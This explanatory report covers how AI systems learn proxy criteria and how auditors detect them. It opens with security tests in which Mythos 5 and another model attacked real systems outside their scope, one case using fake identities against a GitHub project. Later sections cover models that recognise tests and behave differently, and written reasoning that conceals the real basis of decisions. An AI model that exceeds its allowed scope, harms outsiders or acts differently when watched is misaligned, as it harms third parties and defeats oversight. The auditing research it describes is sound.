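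The research model's decision to stop also looks less dependable than it did in July. When Anthropic reran the model from the point where it had recognised the company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have stopped within a hundred actions 43% of the time. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and if they are not, the model might have continued indefinitely.

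In one set of reruns, Anthropic told the same model that it could end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment had made it impossible. The model then always quit within four turns of finding that its target was gone. The instructions in the original run did not include this option.

### A test with the internet deliberately on

Some tests run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, went wrong in July. AISI had intentionally left internet access on during these tests. Its *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve challenges on simulated networks. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Nine of those ten runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

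The most serious incident began after Mythos 5 had failed to solve the challenge by the intended methods. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the model noticed a machine in the simulated network connecting regularly to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It wrongly assumed that an unrelated project there belonged to the system it was supposed to break into. The model seems to have chosen the project because it appeared connected to the target, a criterion similar to "it can be reached". It proposed a harmful change to the project's code and created false identities to vouch for the change, but the project's maintainer refused it.

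AISI's set-up also had faults, although a hidden internet connection cannot explain what happened here. Some prompts contained errors that led the agent to think that no solution existed within the intended scope. In other runs, the agent had everything it needed to solve the task within that scope and still went outside it. The law firm Pinsent Masons, citing AISI's technical report, notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were not allowed to do online. AISI was not certain when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

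AISI and Anthropic each published a further analysis of this case on 23 October. Anthropic's was *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In Anthropic's replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) reports a range of 0% to 13% for three other models.

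The model was much easier to stop before the attack began than afterward. Infobae reports that the 83% fell to 13% when Anthropic edited the model's notes before the attack to warn that real people could be harmed. Once the attack was under way, the model abandoned it in only 2% of replays, or 5% when it saw explicit evidence that the developers were real. Anthropic attributes this to "momentum", meaning that the model's own progress notes made the plan look as if someone had already validated it. The model also described the project's maintainers as part of the simulation while calling other users in the same conversation real people, a distinction that is hard to explain by any general belief about the internet.

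AISI found less benefit from warnings. According to Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5*, AISI researchers told the model plainly that the target was a real person unconnected to the test, and the rate of attacks did not fall. The wording or timing of the warnings may explain why the two results differ.

### The dispute over the cause

Jake Moore, an adviser at the security company ESET, called Anthropic's July cases "a clear design fault" in ITPro's *Anthropic joins OpenAI in admitting loss of control in cybersecurity tests*. He argued that models interact with the outside world only if people give them the access or tools. Anthropic wrote in July that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment.

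A good deal of evidence supports this. None of Anthropic's cases would have occurred in a sealed environment. The prompts contained a false statement and lacked the kind of written limits on scope that human security testers must follow. In two cases, the target had disappeared and the agent had no working way to quit.

By September, Anthropic had changed its assessment. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had said. It still blamed a configuration error for letting the models out, but now also blamed biased reasoning and recklessness, by which it meant a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

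Different models behaved differently in the same situation, so the set-up cannot be the whole explanation. Anthropic gave several models the transcript of the PyPI case up to the moment of commitment. Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of reruns, while the newer Opus 5 held back in all of them. The order reversed at the point where the research model had begun to attack neighbouring machines, where Mythos 5 held back about 38% of the time and Opus 5 almost never did. These results therefore do not support a simple ranking of the models from reckless to careful.

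Anthropic also built simulated exercises whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 12% for Sonnet 5. All three models faced the same kind of exercise, so the differences again point to something in the models. The absolute rates are less informative, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and, in every harmful run, the model had correctly said that its surroundings were in some way fake.

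Training may have encouraged that conclusion. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that it was in a simulation. The websites in those episodes were mock-ups. Anthropic suggests that because so many training environments are simulations, its models may tend to assume they are in one when unsure. If so, the model would have learned to treat "this is only a simulation" as a proxy for "this will hurt nobody", and training would have given it little reason to check that proxy.

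That account is still a hypothesis. The behaviour became less common during Mythos 5's training, and Anthropic found no definite root cause. But it found that training could reduce biased reasoning. One version of Mythos 5 was trained with more exercises in setting appropriate limits, including some that rewarded it for accepting that a task was blocked. That version averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with about 4.1 for the released version. Anthropic had left such exercises out of the released version's training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. It now considers that omission a mistake.

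METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, may provide an outside judgement. In September it agreed to investigate Anthropic's four cases over an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, is separate from that investigation and relies solely on Anthropic's internal risk report from August.

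### What a controlled comparison would need

The incidents cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. BTW Media points out that the 141,006 runs differed in model, exercise, date and opportunity, and that four of the six affected runs reached the same organisation. AISI's figures come closer to a comparison between the models, with unsanctioned actions in 21% of the Mythos 5 runs and 3% of the GPT-5.6 Sol runs. But some of those runs had faulty prompts, and the runs were not independent because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

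A controlled comparison would give every model the same exercise from the beginning, instead of asking it to continue another model's attack. The testers would write down the intended set in advance and then change one condition at a time:

- whether an outside machine has the same name as the target
- whether it is on the exercise's own network or elsewhere online
- whether the prompt says that there is no internet access
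- whether the prompt lists the systems in scope
- whether the agent has a working way to give up

These five conditions combine into 32 versions of the exercise, so comparing two models with 50 runs of each version would take 3,200 runs. If a model selects by name, it should attack whichever target has the name, even when the prompt correctly says that the internet is real. If it was reasoning from the false statement, removing the statement should eliminate most of the attacks. If only the way out has an effect, that would suggest that the model had been looking for any target because it could not stop.

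The testers would have to own the outside machine, so that no real company is harmed, and still make it look entirely real to the agent, which may be the hardest condition to meet. If the agent recognizes the machine as part of the test, its attack is weak evidence of what it would do to a stranger's computer.

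## Detecting a learned proxy from behaviour

An auditor can often find a learned proxy without examining the component's internals, by testing the component on chosen cases or studying decisions it has already made. Outsiders rarely get access to a commercial model's internals, so this is usually their only option. Four common methods are minimal pairs, test sets that separate the proxy from the core feature, comparisons between subgroups, and reviews of action logs.

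### Minimal pairs

A *minimal pair* consists of two inputs that differ in one property only. The auditor needs a set of realistic cases and a property to test, such as the tone of a loan application. They write each case in two versions, give both to the component and count the pairs in which the decision changes. If b applications succeed only in the formal version and c only in the casual one, *McNemar's test* computes

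(b − c)² / (b + c)

Suppose a model decides 1,000 pairs of applications, where each pair contains a formal and a casual version of the same application. It approves 60 applicants only when they write formally and 30 only when they write casually. McNemar's test squares the difference between these two counts and divides it by their sum, which gives 900/90 = 10. If tone had no effect, the result would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time and would reach 10 less than once in 600 tests. Formal writing raises the approval rate by 30 in 1,000, or 3 percentage points.

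Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, ran such tests on seven language models that decided on job candidates, loans and university applications. They used 766 to 2,500 pairs for each property and found 52 effects, averaging 3.4 points, from properties that the models seldom gave as a reason. Formal writing raised loan approvals by 3.3 points in one Gemma model and 4.4 in another. QwQ-32B was 4 points more likely to interview candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job description mentioned no languages. Every gender effect favoured women, and every race or ethnicity effect favoured minorities.

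For 17 of the 52 effects, the 95% confidence interval includes zero. The effects are less uncertain than this implies, because the intervals come from a formula for two independent groups, which ignores the pairing and makes the intervals too wide.

A bigger danger is an edit that changes more than one property. A language model wrote the edits in this study, and a second model rejected 42% of the candidate properties because their edits were not clean enough. Some flawed edits still got through. In one published pair about a holiday loan, the casual applicant wants to relax and have a great time, while the formal one wants his family to recharge and create lasting memories. The model being tested may have responded to the mention of family rather than the tone.

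Even a clean edit can be ambiguous, because speaking Spanish is a skill but may also suggest ethnicity. The researchers therefore tried French, German and Mandarin as well, with 200 pairs for each language in each of four other models. Spanish raised the interview rate by 3.5 to 5 points. French and German changed it by between −2.5 and +2 points, and Mandarin had a large effect in only one model. This points to ethnicity or culture more than to a general preference for people who speak additional languages, but none of these small tests was conclusive.

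Testing many properties also produces false alarms. An auditor who tests 200 properties at the 5% level should expect 200 × 0.05 = 10 false alarms even if none of the properties matters. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the level by the number of tests, here giving 0.00025, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less. However, it also makes each test less sensitive. Arcuschin and colleagues calculate that with 1,600 pairs, a test can detect an effect of 3.1 points at the 5% level, but only effects of at least 4.6 points at the 0.1% level.

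### Test sets that separate the proxy from the core feature

An auditor can also test for a proxy without editing cases, by collecting labelled ones in which the suspected proxy and the core feature disagree. For the city's pipe model, these are houses with lead pipes but no old tree, and houses with copper pipes and an old tree. The auditor compares the model's accuracy on these houses with its accuracy on ordinary ones. Moving the coin in CoinRun was a test of this kind.

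A model that relies entirely on trees will get every one of these houses wrong. If the auditor removed the trees from the photographs instead, the model would have to guess, and would be right about half the time if half the houses had lead. Cases where the proxy predicts the wrong answer therefore give a clearer result than cases where it is missing.

*Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) used the weaker version to evaluate a training method that gives models both labels and the reasons for them. The researchers added misleading features to the training data and tested the models on clean data, where a model that had learned those features would fail. Models trained with reasons were the most accurate on the clean data for every data set and sample size.

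The researchers could easily make clean data in that experiment because they had planted the features themselves. The city would have to find its houses, and these might be difficult for other reasons. For example, streets without trees may also have the worst survey reports. If accuracy fell from 97% to 85%, the auditor could test a model that doesn't use photographs on the same houses. If that model's accuracy fell just as far, the trees would not be the cause. The test set may also contain another proxy that nobody has noticed, like the portable X-ray machine at the second hospital.

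### Comparing subgroups

If the auditor can neither edit cases nor collect new ones, existing records may be enough. The auditor divides them into groups and calculates how often the component selects cases in each group and how often it is wrong about them, because a good average can hide a large difference between groups. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes models for detecting collapsed lungs that relied on chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 patients with a collapsed lung have a drain, and that a model detects 98% of these but only 50% of the others. It detects 88% overall, but most of the patients it misses have no drain because they have not yet been treated.

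The same pattern of errors can arise without a proxy. Vieira and colleagues (2025), cited in *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026), found that skin lesion classifiers consistently did worse on melanoma, the less common class, across standard benchmarks. The models may have had too few melanomas to learn from. Eyuboglu and colleagues list three reasons a model may fail on a subgroup: the subgroup is rare in the training data, its labels are unreliable, or the model relies on a feature correlated with the label. Only the last involves a learned proxy, and the error rates do not show which reason applies.

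Small differences also take many cases to establish. Suppose that a component selects 12% of one group and 9% of another. The auditor wants to test at the 5% level with 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The number of cases needed in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.12 × 0.88 + 0.09 × 0.91) / (0.12 − 0.09)² ≈ 1,630

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the power. Halving the difference would roughly quadruple the number.

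Minimal pairs can need far fewer cases, because the two versions differ only in the property being tested. If the component selected 4% of cases only when the property was present and 1% only when it was absent, about 430 pairs would be enough to detect the same 3-point difference. Pairs also show that the property itself changed the decision, which a comparison of groups, such as the Rotterdam figures for parents, cannot show.

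### Reviewing action logs

An agent leaves a log of the commands it ran, the addresses it contacted and the tools it called, often with its written reasoning. A reviewer compares the targets in this log with the intended set and lists the actions that fall outside it. The list may reveal the criterion the agent used. If the subagent that looked for studies on sleeping pills ran a command to keep only .gov and .edu addresses, the filter is in the log. If it skipped the other pages without running such a command, the reviewer has to infer the filter from the pages it opened.

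Reading a sample of logs rarely uncovers a rare failure. Anthropic's initial review of its security tests found six affected runs among 141,006. Someone who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would miss all six with a probability of

(1 − 1,000/141,006)⁶ ≈ 0.96

Reviewers would have to read about 55,000 logs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case. In practice, a program has to search all the logs, and it finds only what its programmers thought to look for. Anthropic's first search, for example, missed one case.

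A model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to the criterion it uses. In one of Arcuschin and colleagues' tests, describing loan applicants as members of an ethnic minority raised Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by 6 percentage points, but the model cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of the decisions that changed. One applicant was a janitor who reported an income of $156,564. When he was described as Caucasian, the model rejected him on the grounds that the income was suspiciously high for a janitor and might indicate fraud. When he was described as African American, the model approved the loan and described the same income as strong. A reviewer who read either explanation alone would probably find it sensible.

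How often a property comes up in responses also varies by model and task. One property related to race came up in 6% of GPT-4.1's responses and 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's. English proficiency affected some models' loan decisions without appearing in their reasoning. In a hiring test, it changed the interview rate by 21.5 points but was openly cited in 79% of the model's responses, so a reviewer would have found it easily.

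### Where the hypotheses come from

The main limit of all these methods is that somebody has to suspect the proxy first. The auditor must choose a property to edit, cases to collect, groups to compare or actions to search for. If the city tests its pipe model for differences by district, price and building material, the model may pass every test and still select houses by their trees.

Some algorithms automatically look for subgroups on which the model fails. They represent each case as a list of numbers, so that similar cases lie close together, and search for regions where the model makes many mistakes. A person then looks at the cases in a region and tries to name what they have in common. Domino, an algorithm by Eyuboglu and colleagues, also suggests a description in words.

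Domino's developers built 1,235 tests, each with a subgroup on which the model was known to fail. Domino identified 36% of the subgroups, while earlier algorithms identified no more than 23%. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) later compared four algorithms in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* and reported the results separately by the cause of the failure. When the cause was a planted correlation, 47.4% of the best algorithm's top ten cases belonged to the planted subgroup, compared with about 61% for rare and for mislabelled subgroups. The algorithm was therefore worse at finding learned proxies than the other kinds of failure, and a person checking its top ten cases for a proxy would on average see about five irrelevant ones.

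A subgroup found this way is only a guess. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) warns that a model that fails on the cases in such a subgroup often does not fail on the whole group they seem to represent. This happens because the algorithm chose those cases partly for being misclassified. Suppose it returns 40 misclassified houses, most with slate roofs. The auditor should check every house with a slate roof before concluding that slate roofs are the problem, and may find that the model gets 97% of them right. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) therefore treats each discovered subgroup as a hypothesis and validates it separately.

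A language model can also propose properties to test. In Arcuschin and colleagues' study, a model was given 30 of the inputs, but none of the decisions, and listed features that might influence those decisions. To check the procedure, the researchers instructed a model to secretly apply a bias for or against each of 20 properties, and the procedure detected 34 of the 40 biases. It missed the other six, although their effects were statistically significant, because the program that checked the model's reasoning wrongly recorded that the model had cited the property.

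That 85% is a good result for the testing stage. It does not measure whether the language model would have thought of the right property, because the researchers planted only properties the model had already proposed. A bias created by an explicit instruction may also be stronger and more consistent than one learned in training.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) applies a similar idea to graders. It took 50 pairs of answers that a reward model had scored, generated possible explanations for each preference, and tested the explanations on altered answers. Six candidate biases remained. Three reward models trained on new data built from such findings improved on two benchmarks of grader bias, which suggests that at least some of the explanations were right.

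Another approach is to train several models that all fit the training data but disagree on other inputs. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) illustrates this with photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. One model could learn to recognise the animals and another the backgrounds, and both would classify every training photograph correctly. Their answers for a photograph of a cow in the desert would show whether each model had learned the animals or the backgrounds.

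Training the network repeatedly may not produce both models, because simplicity bias pushes every copy towards the easier criterion. Lee and colleagues therefore train one network with several outputs. They train each output to fit the labelled examples, while making the outputs' predictions as statistically independent as possible on unlabelled examples from the new conditions. Rewarding disagreement would not work, because one output could use the same feature as another and give the opposite answer.

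The algorithm then ranks the new cases by how much the outputs disagree, and a person labels the top few. In tests where a misleading feature matched the training labels perfectly, four such labels gave higher accuracy than two other methods achieved with 128. This result doesn't show how often the method exposes a planted proxy, but an auditor can still use the disputed cases. The city could look at the houses on which the outputs disagree, notice the trees, and check which output its own model matches.

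The method needs examples on which the criteria give different answers, but these examples don't need labels. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) tries to avoid this requirement by encouraging disagreement on difficult training examples. But if lead and old trees always occur together in the training data, disagreement on those examples cannot separate the two criteria.

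### Held-out proxies

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, October 2026) proposed withholding whole requirements from training, as engineers already do with examples. The proposal assumes that nobody can write down the real aim in full, but that designers can write many partial versions of it. Each is a specified proxy with three parts: a measure of loss, a set of situations in which to measure it, and the highest acceptable loss. For a self-driving car, one proxy might measure how closely the car imitates human drivers on ordinary roads, and another how often it collides in rare emergencies.

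Developers train the model on some proxies for the real aim and test it on others. The score is the share of proxies on which the model's loss exceeds the acceptable level, so a driving model cannot make up for collisions with very good imitation on ordinary roads. If the model does well on the training proxies but badly on the new ones, it has probably learned something narrower than the real aim.

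The paper calculates how many new proxies are necessary. Suppose developers want to reject a model that misses the limit by more than γ on more than a share ε of all the proxies, and will accept a probability δ of passing such a model by mistake. It is enough to draw

2 ln(1/δ) / ε proxies, with ln 2 / (2γ²) examples for each

and to accept the model only if it passes them all. This many examples will reveal a violation larger than γ at least half the time. Each proxy drawn therefore has a chance of at least ε/2 of exposing a bad model, and after n draws the chance that none has done so is at most e^(−nε/2), which equals δ for the number given. With ε and δ at 5% and γ at 0.1, developers need 120 proxies and 35 examples for each, or 4,200 examples in total.

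Testing a model against a list of requirements can reveal a learned proxy that nobody suspected, such as the use of trees as a sign of lead. If the city's list includes finding lead in new districts, in winter photographs and on streets with recent building work, one of these requirements may happen to separate lead from trees. But the tests can easily miss a failure confined to a few requirements. A model that violates one requirement in a hundred would pass all 120 tests about 30% of the time, even if every test were perfect.

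The guarantee also depends on the collection of proxies the developers draw from. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that a collection with many near-duplicates may leave important aspects of the task untested. They suggest that an AI agent could write the requirements, but it might share blind spots with the model under test. If developers use the results to change the model, they need new proxies for the next test. The proposal consists of theorems, and it is not yet known how many training proxies a model needs before it does well on unseen ones.

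Some existing evaluations come close to testing for a learned proxy. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) tests whether AI agents can improve language models, using two sets of questions for each ability that don't overlap. The agent sees detailed results from one set while it works, and the researchers score the model on the other only at the end. A model that improves only on the set the agent could see has adapted to the feedback without gaining the ability. Secrecy matters because developers can optimise for any fixed public test. *PACE* (2026), which predicts agents' performance from a small set of test questions, recommends changing the questions regularly, keeping them private or drawing new ones for each evaluation.

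### When a model recognises the test

A language model responds to everything in its input, including signs that a case is artificial, such as an invented company or an unlikely combination of details. One loan applicant in Arcuschin and colleagues' data, for example, is called Miguel Garcia and belongs to a Hindu organisation or faith. If training has linked such signs to a certain behaviour, the model may use one criterion in tests and another in real use, whether or not it has anything like an intention to deceive. Its behaviour may be better or worse in tests. A model might treat applicants more equally during an audit, while an agent that takes its surroundings for a simulation might attack computers it would otherwise leave alone.

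Minimal pairs are vulnerable to models that recognise tests, because both versions of a case usually look equally artificial. Suppose a model would select 12% of one group and 9% of another in real use, but recognises nine test cases in ten and applies the lower rate to both groups in those cases. The measured difference shrinks from 3 points to 0.3, and detecting it by comparing two separate groups would take about 145,000 cases in each instead of 1,630. Test sets that separate the proxy from the core feature have the same weakness, and their cases may be easier to recognise because they are unusual by design. Held-out proxies do not help if they all look like tests, since a model could pass all 120 and behave differently in use.

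Subgroup comparisons and logs from ordinary work avoid the problem because they use records of real decisions. A model that detects monitoring might still leave its reasons out of the log, but the log would show its actions. When Arcuschin and colleagues planted biases in a model, they told it that a detection system would analyse its response and that it must not mention the property it was biased about. Its decisions still revealed the bias in 34 of 40 cases. However, the instructions also told the model to keep applying the bias, so the experiment does not show what would happen if a model changed its decisions as well as hiding its reasons.

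Auditors can make test cases harder for the component to recognise by editing real files instead of inventing new ones, and by mixing the test cases into ordinary work. They can also compare how often the component selects similar cases in tests and in real use. If the rates differ, the component is probably responding to the test itself, and auditors should rely on the records from real use.

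## Detecting a learned proxy inside the model

An auditor who has a model's weights can look for proxies inside it instead of relying only on guesses about which proxy to test for. A neural network computes its output through many layers of intermediate numbers, called *activations*, which the auditor can record. The auditor can trace which parts of an input contributed to the output, check what information the activations contain, and change the activations to see whether the output changes.

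### Attribution maps

An *attribution map* scores each part of an input by its contribution to the output. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, made such maps for image classifiers. Their method starts with the model's score for, say, "horse" and passes it backwards through the network. Each neuron divides its share among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed. For example, if a neuron has a share of 5, and two inputs contributed 8 and 2 to its activation, they receive 4 and 1. The pixels' scores add up to the original score for "horse".

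The researchers compared two classifiers that both did very well on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. The maps for the first, a deep neural network, highlighted the horse and its rider. The maps for the second, an older type of classifier, highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source. Nobody had noticed the tags, which also appeared in the held-out photographs.

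The researchers edited the photographs to check what they had inferred from the maps. When they cut out the tag, the older classifier's score for "horse" fell considerably, while the network's hardly changed. When they added the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". Each edited photograph forms a minimal pair with its original, and the researchers knew from the maps which property to edit.

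The title refers to a horse named Hans who seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was responding to his questioners' subtle facial expressions and could not answer without seeing a face.

Thousands of maps are too many to study one by one, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also grouped similar maps automatically. The older classifier's horse maps fell into four groups. One group highlighted the horse and rider, another highlighted the hurdles and other surroundings of riding, and the remaining two highlighted the tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones.

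The grouping also exposed a proxy in the network that had seemed sound. That network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the others. The padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had missed this when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

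The tag and the borders were easy to recognise once the maps highlighted them, because each is in a specific part of the image. A map is less helpful with a proxy such as the sharpness of an X-ray, which is a property of the whole image. Even a map that highlights the lungs doesn't show whether the model responds to signs of disease there or to the brightness of that region.

### Whether people notice the snow

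An explanation also has to lead its reader to the right conclusion. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, tested this with a classifier they had deliberately trained badly, using 20 photographs that showed wolves in snow and huskies without snow. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

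Twenty-seven graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course looked at ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were correct, but the classifier had called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students then saw the same photographs with explanations showing which parts had influenced each prediction.

| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
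| Trusted the classifier to work in the real world | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

No comparison group saw the photographs twice without explanations, so some students may have changed their answers only because the researchers asked again. The task was also easier than most real audits, since the classifier had one crude criterion and both mistakes pointed to it. Even so, fewer than half of the students named snow before they saw the explanations. French, in *War and Technology*, uses the experiment to warn soldiers against trusting automated classifications too readily.

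In another test, Ribeiro and colleagues used two classifiers that distinguished Christian from atheist texts. The first relied on features such as authors' names, and its accuracy was 94.0% on held-out texts but 57.3% on web pages from elsewhere. The researchers trained the second after removing many such features from the data, and it scored 88.6% on the held-out texts and 69.0% on the web pages. Anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the first classifier, which did worse on the web pages. Most people who saw explanations picked the second, although they were not experts in machine learning.

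### Probes, and why a readable property may be unused

Attribution maps describe a model in terms of its inputs. To test whether a model has inferred something that is not explicit in the input, such as an applicant's race, researchers can train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a property from the model's activations. For the city's pipe model, they would run photographs of houses, labelled by whether old trees are present, through the model and record the activations at one layer. They would train the probe on some of these activations and test it on the rest. If the probe is right far more often than chance, the activations contain information about trees.

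The model may still make no use of that information. Suppose that one activation, *a*, is +1 when the survey reports lead and −1 when it doesn't, and another, *t*, is +1 when there is an old tree and −1 when there is none. Compare two models:

model A: score = 2a

model B: score = 2t

A probe that reads *t* detects trees perfectly in both models. But changing *t* from +1 to −1 leaves model A's score the same and reverses the sign of model B's. Under Datta and colleagues' two-part definition, the probe establishes association, but establishing influence requires changing *t*.

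Language models often contain information that a given decision doesn't use, because predicting text requires them to represent many properties and any one decision may depend on only a few. A probe also requires labelled examples of the property, so someone has to suspect the property before they can probe for it.

### Changing an activation

A *causal intervention* changes part of a model's computation and leaves the rest alone. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, explain it with a model that has to continue "The teacher" with "is" or "are". They measure the model's preference by

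m = ln P("are") − ln P("is")

They run the model on "The teachers" and record the value of one activation. They then run it on "The teacher", but replace that activation with the recorded value. The effect of the activation is

m(with the replaced value) − m(without it)

For example, if *m* rises from −3 to −1, the effect is 2, and the odds of "are" against "is" increase by a factor of e², or about 7.4. The activation therefore influences the choice of verb. If researchers have no suitable second input, they can instead set the activation to zero, which they call *ablating* it.

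A large model has too many activations to test each one this way, so Marks and colleagues use an approximation that estimates many effects at once. A more basic difficulty is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. An auditor who finds an influential neuron may still not know which criterion it represents.

### Features that people can read

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that breaks activations down into parts that are easier to interpret. It approximates a list of activations, x, as a sum of *features*:

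x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is a fixed direction, or pattern across the activations, and each f is the strength of that pattern for the current input. The term b is the same for every input, and ε is the part of the activations that the sum does not reproduce. Training makes ε small while keeping most of the strengths at zero, so only a few features are active for any one input. People name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

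This method can find a property that nobody suspected beforehand. Marks and colleagues used such features to remove a gender cue from a classifier that read short professional biographies and labeled each person a professor or a nurse. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The classifier was built on Pythia-70M, a very small language model.

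The researchers estimated how much each feature affected the classifier's answers and found 67 that mattered. They inspected these by hand and judged 55 of them irrelevant to the profession, such as features that promoted female-associated words. They then ablated the 55 features and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

| Classifier | Answer matches profession | Answer matches gender | Accuracy in the worst group |
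|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After removal and further training on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

In the second column, a match means the classifier answered "professor" for a man or "nurse" for a woman. Answers unrelated to gender would match half the time.

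The classifier's answers stopped following gender once these features were removed, which is strong evidence that it had used them. Further training on the same biased biographies did not bring the gender cue back, whereas the census tree rebuilt a proxy for marital status after researchers deleted the obvious input. Individual neurons were much less useful. The researchers could interpret almost none of them, and even when they used the balanced data to choose 55 to remove, accuracy reached only 75.5%.

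However, the people who judged the features had designed the experiment and knew that gender was the unwanted cue. Someone who did not know the proxy might have kept some of the features these people removed. The features also omit the part of the computation in ε, which accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations. A criterion in that part has no readable name. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the task with three language models and achieved similar accuracy with fewer features and much less computing time, particularly on large models.

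### Race and gender in hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, applied an intervention to a bias that nobody had deliberately introduced. They gave language models real résumés from the information technology sector, varied the signs of each candidate's race and gender, and had the models decide whom to interview. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate.

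With simple prompts, the models showed almost no bias. The researchers then added realistic details, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture. In Mistral Small 24B, the gap between the interview rates of Black and White candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. Across the study, the gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. When the researchers removed the phrases about diversity from one company's description, the gaps stayed about the same size.

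To test whether the models' internal representations of race and gender caused these gaps, the researchers edited the activations of four models with public weights. They first ran the models on a separate set of artificial scenarios and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between two groups' averages, after some rescaling, gave a direction *u* for race and another for gender. They also calculated *b*, the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. While a model was reading a résumé, they changed each list of activations, *v*, to

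v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

The term v·u measures how far the activations extend in the direction *u*. If the averages for the two groups are 4 and 2, the midpoint is 3. A résumé at 3.8 moves to 3, as does every other résumé, so the model can no longer distinguish them along that direction. The researchers made this change in every layer and for every word or part of a word.

The gaps usually fell to less than 1 point and always to less than 2.5. In settings where there had been no bias, the edit changed average interview rates by at most 1.8 points. Scores on a broad knowledge test fell by less than half a point in two models but by 1.1 and 3.7 points in two versions of Gemma 3. Setting the directions to zero, a cruder intervention, had damaged the Gemma 3 models so badly that they could not give valid answers. When an ablation changes a model's decisions, an auditor therefore has to check whether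 the ablation removed a criterion or broke the model.

The edit also helped explain a less obvious bias. The researchers removed the names from the résumés and added membership of a college's alumni group. The models favoured candidates from Howard University and Morehouse College, which have historically served Black students, over those from Georgetown and Emory. Prestige or region could also have caused this gap, but the edit greatly reduced it, even though the edit's directions came from scenarios unrelated to these colleges. This suggests that the models had inferred race from the college and used it. The evidence is not conclusive, because an edit to every layer may also remove other information that correlates with race.

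### What written reasoning reveals and omits

The models' written reasoning did not reveal the hiring bias, though it is much easier to examine than activations. Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations of three commercial models for references to race or gender, first by keyword and then with GPT-4o, and found none. They also looked at 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the demographic signals changed, and its reasoning never acknowledged those signals.

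Earlier work had found similar omissions under more artificial conditions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Turpin and colleagues (2023) added misleading cues to prompts, such as putting the correct answer in the same position in every example or attributing an answer to an authority. The cues systematically influenced the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention them.

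Researchers have since turned this into a standard measurement. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint that points to one answer, and select the cases where the hint changed the answer. They count how often the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint in those cases. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

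Young's study tested 12 models with public weights on 498 questions, using six kinds of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. When the hint was an answer suggested by the user, the models acknowledged it in 53.9% of cases. The lowest rate for any kind of hint was 35.5%.

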